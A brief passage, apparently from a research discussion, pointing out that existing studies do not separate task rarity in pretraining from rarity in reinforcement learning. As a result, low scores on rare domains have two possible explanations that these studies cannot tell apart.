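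Researchers could separate the two kinds of rarity by making some tasks common in pretraining but rare in reinforcement learning, and others the reverse. None of these studies did this, so a low score on a rare domain could reflect either too little practice during reinforcement learning or a weakness the model had beforehand.
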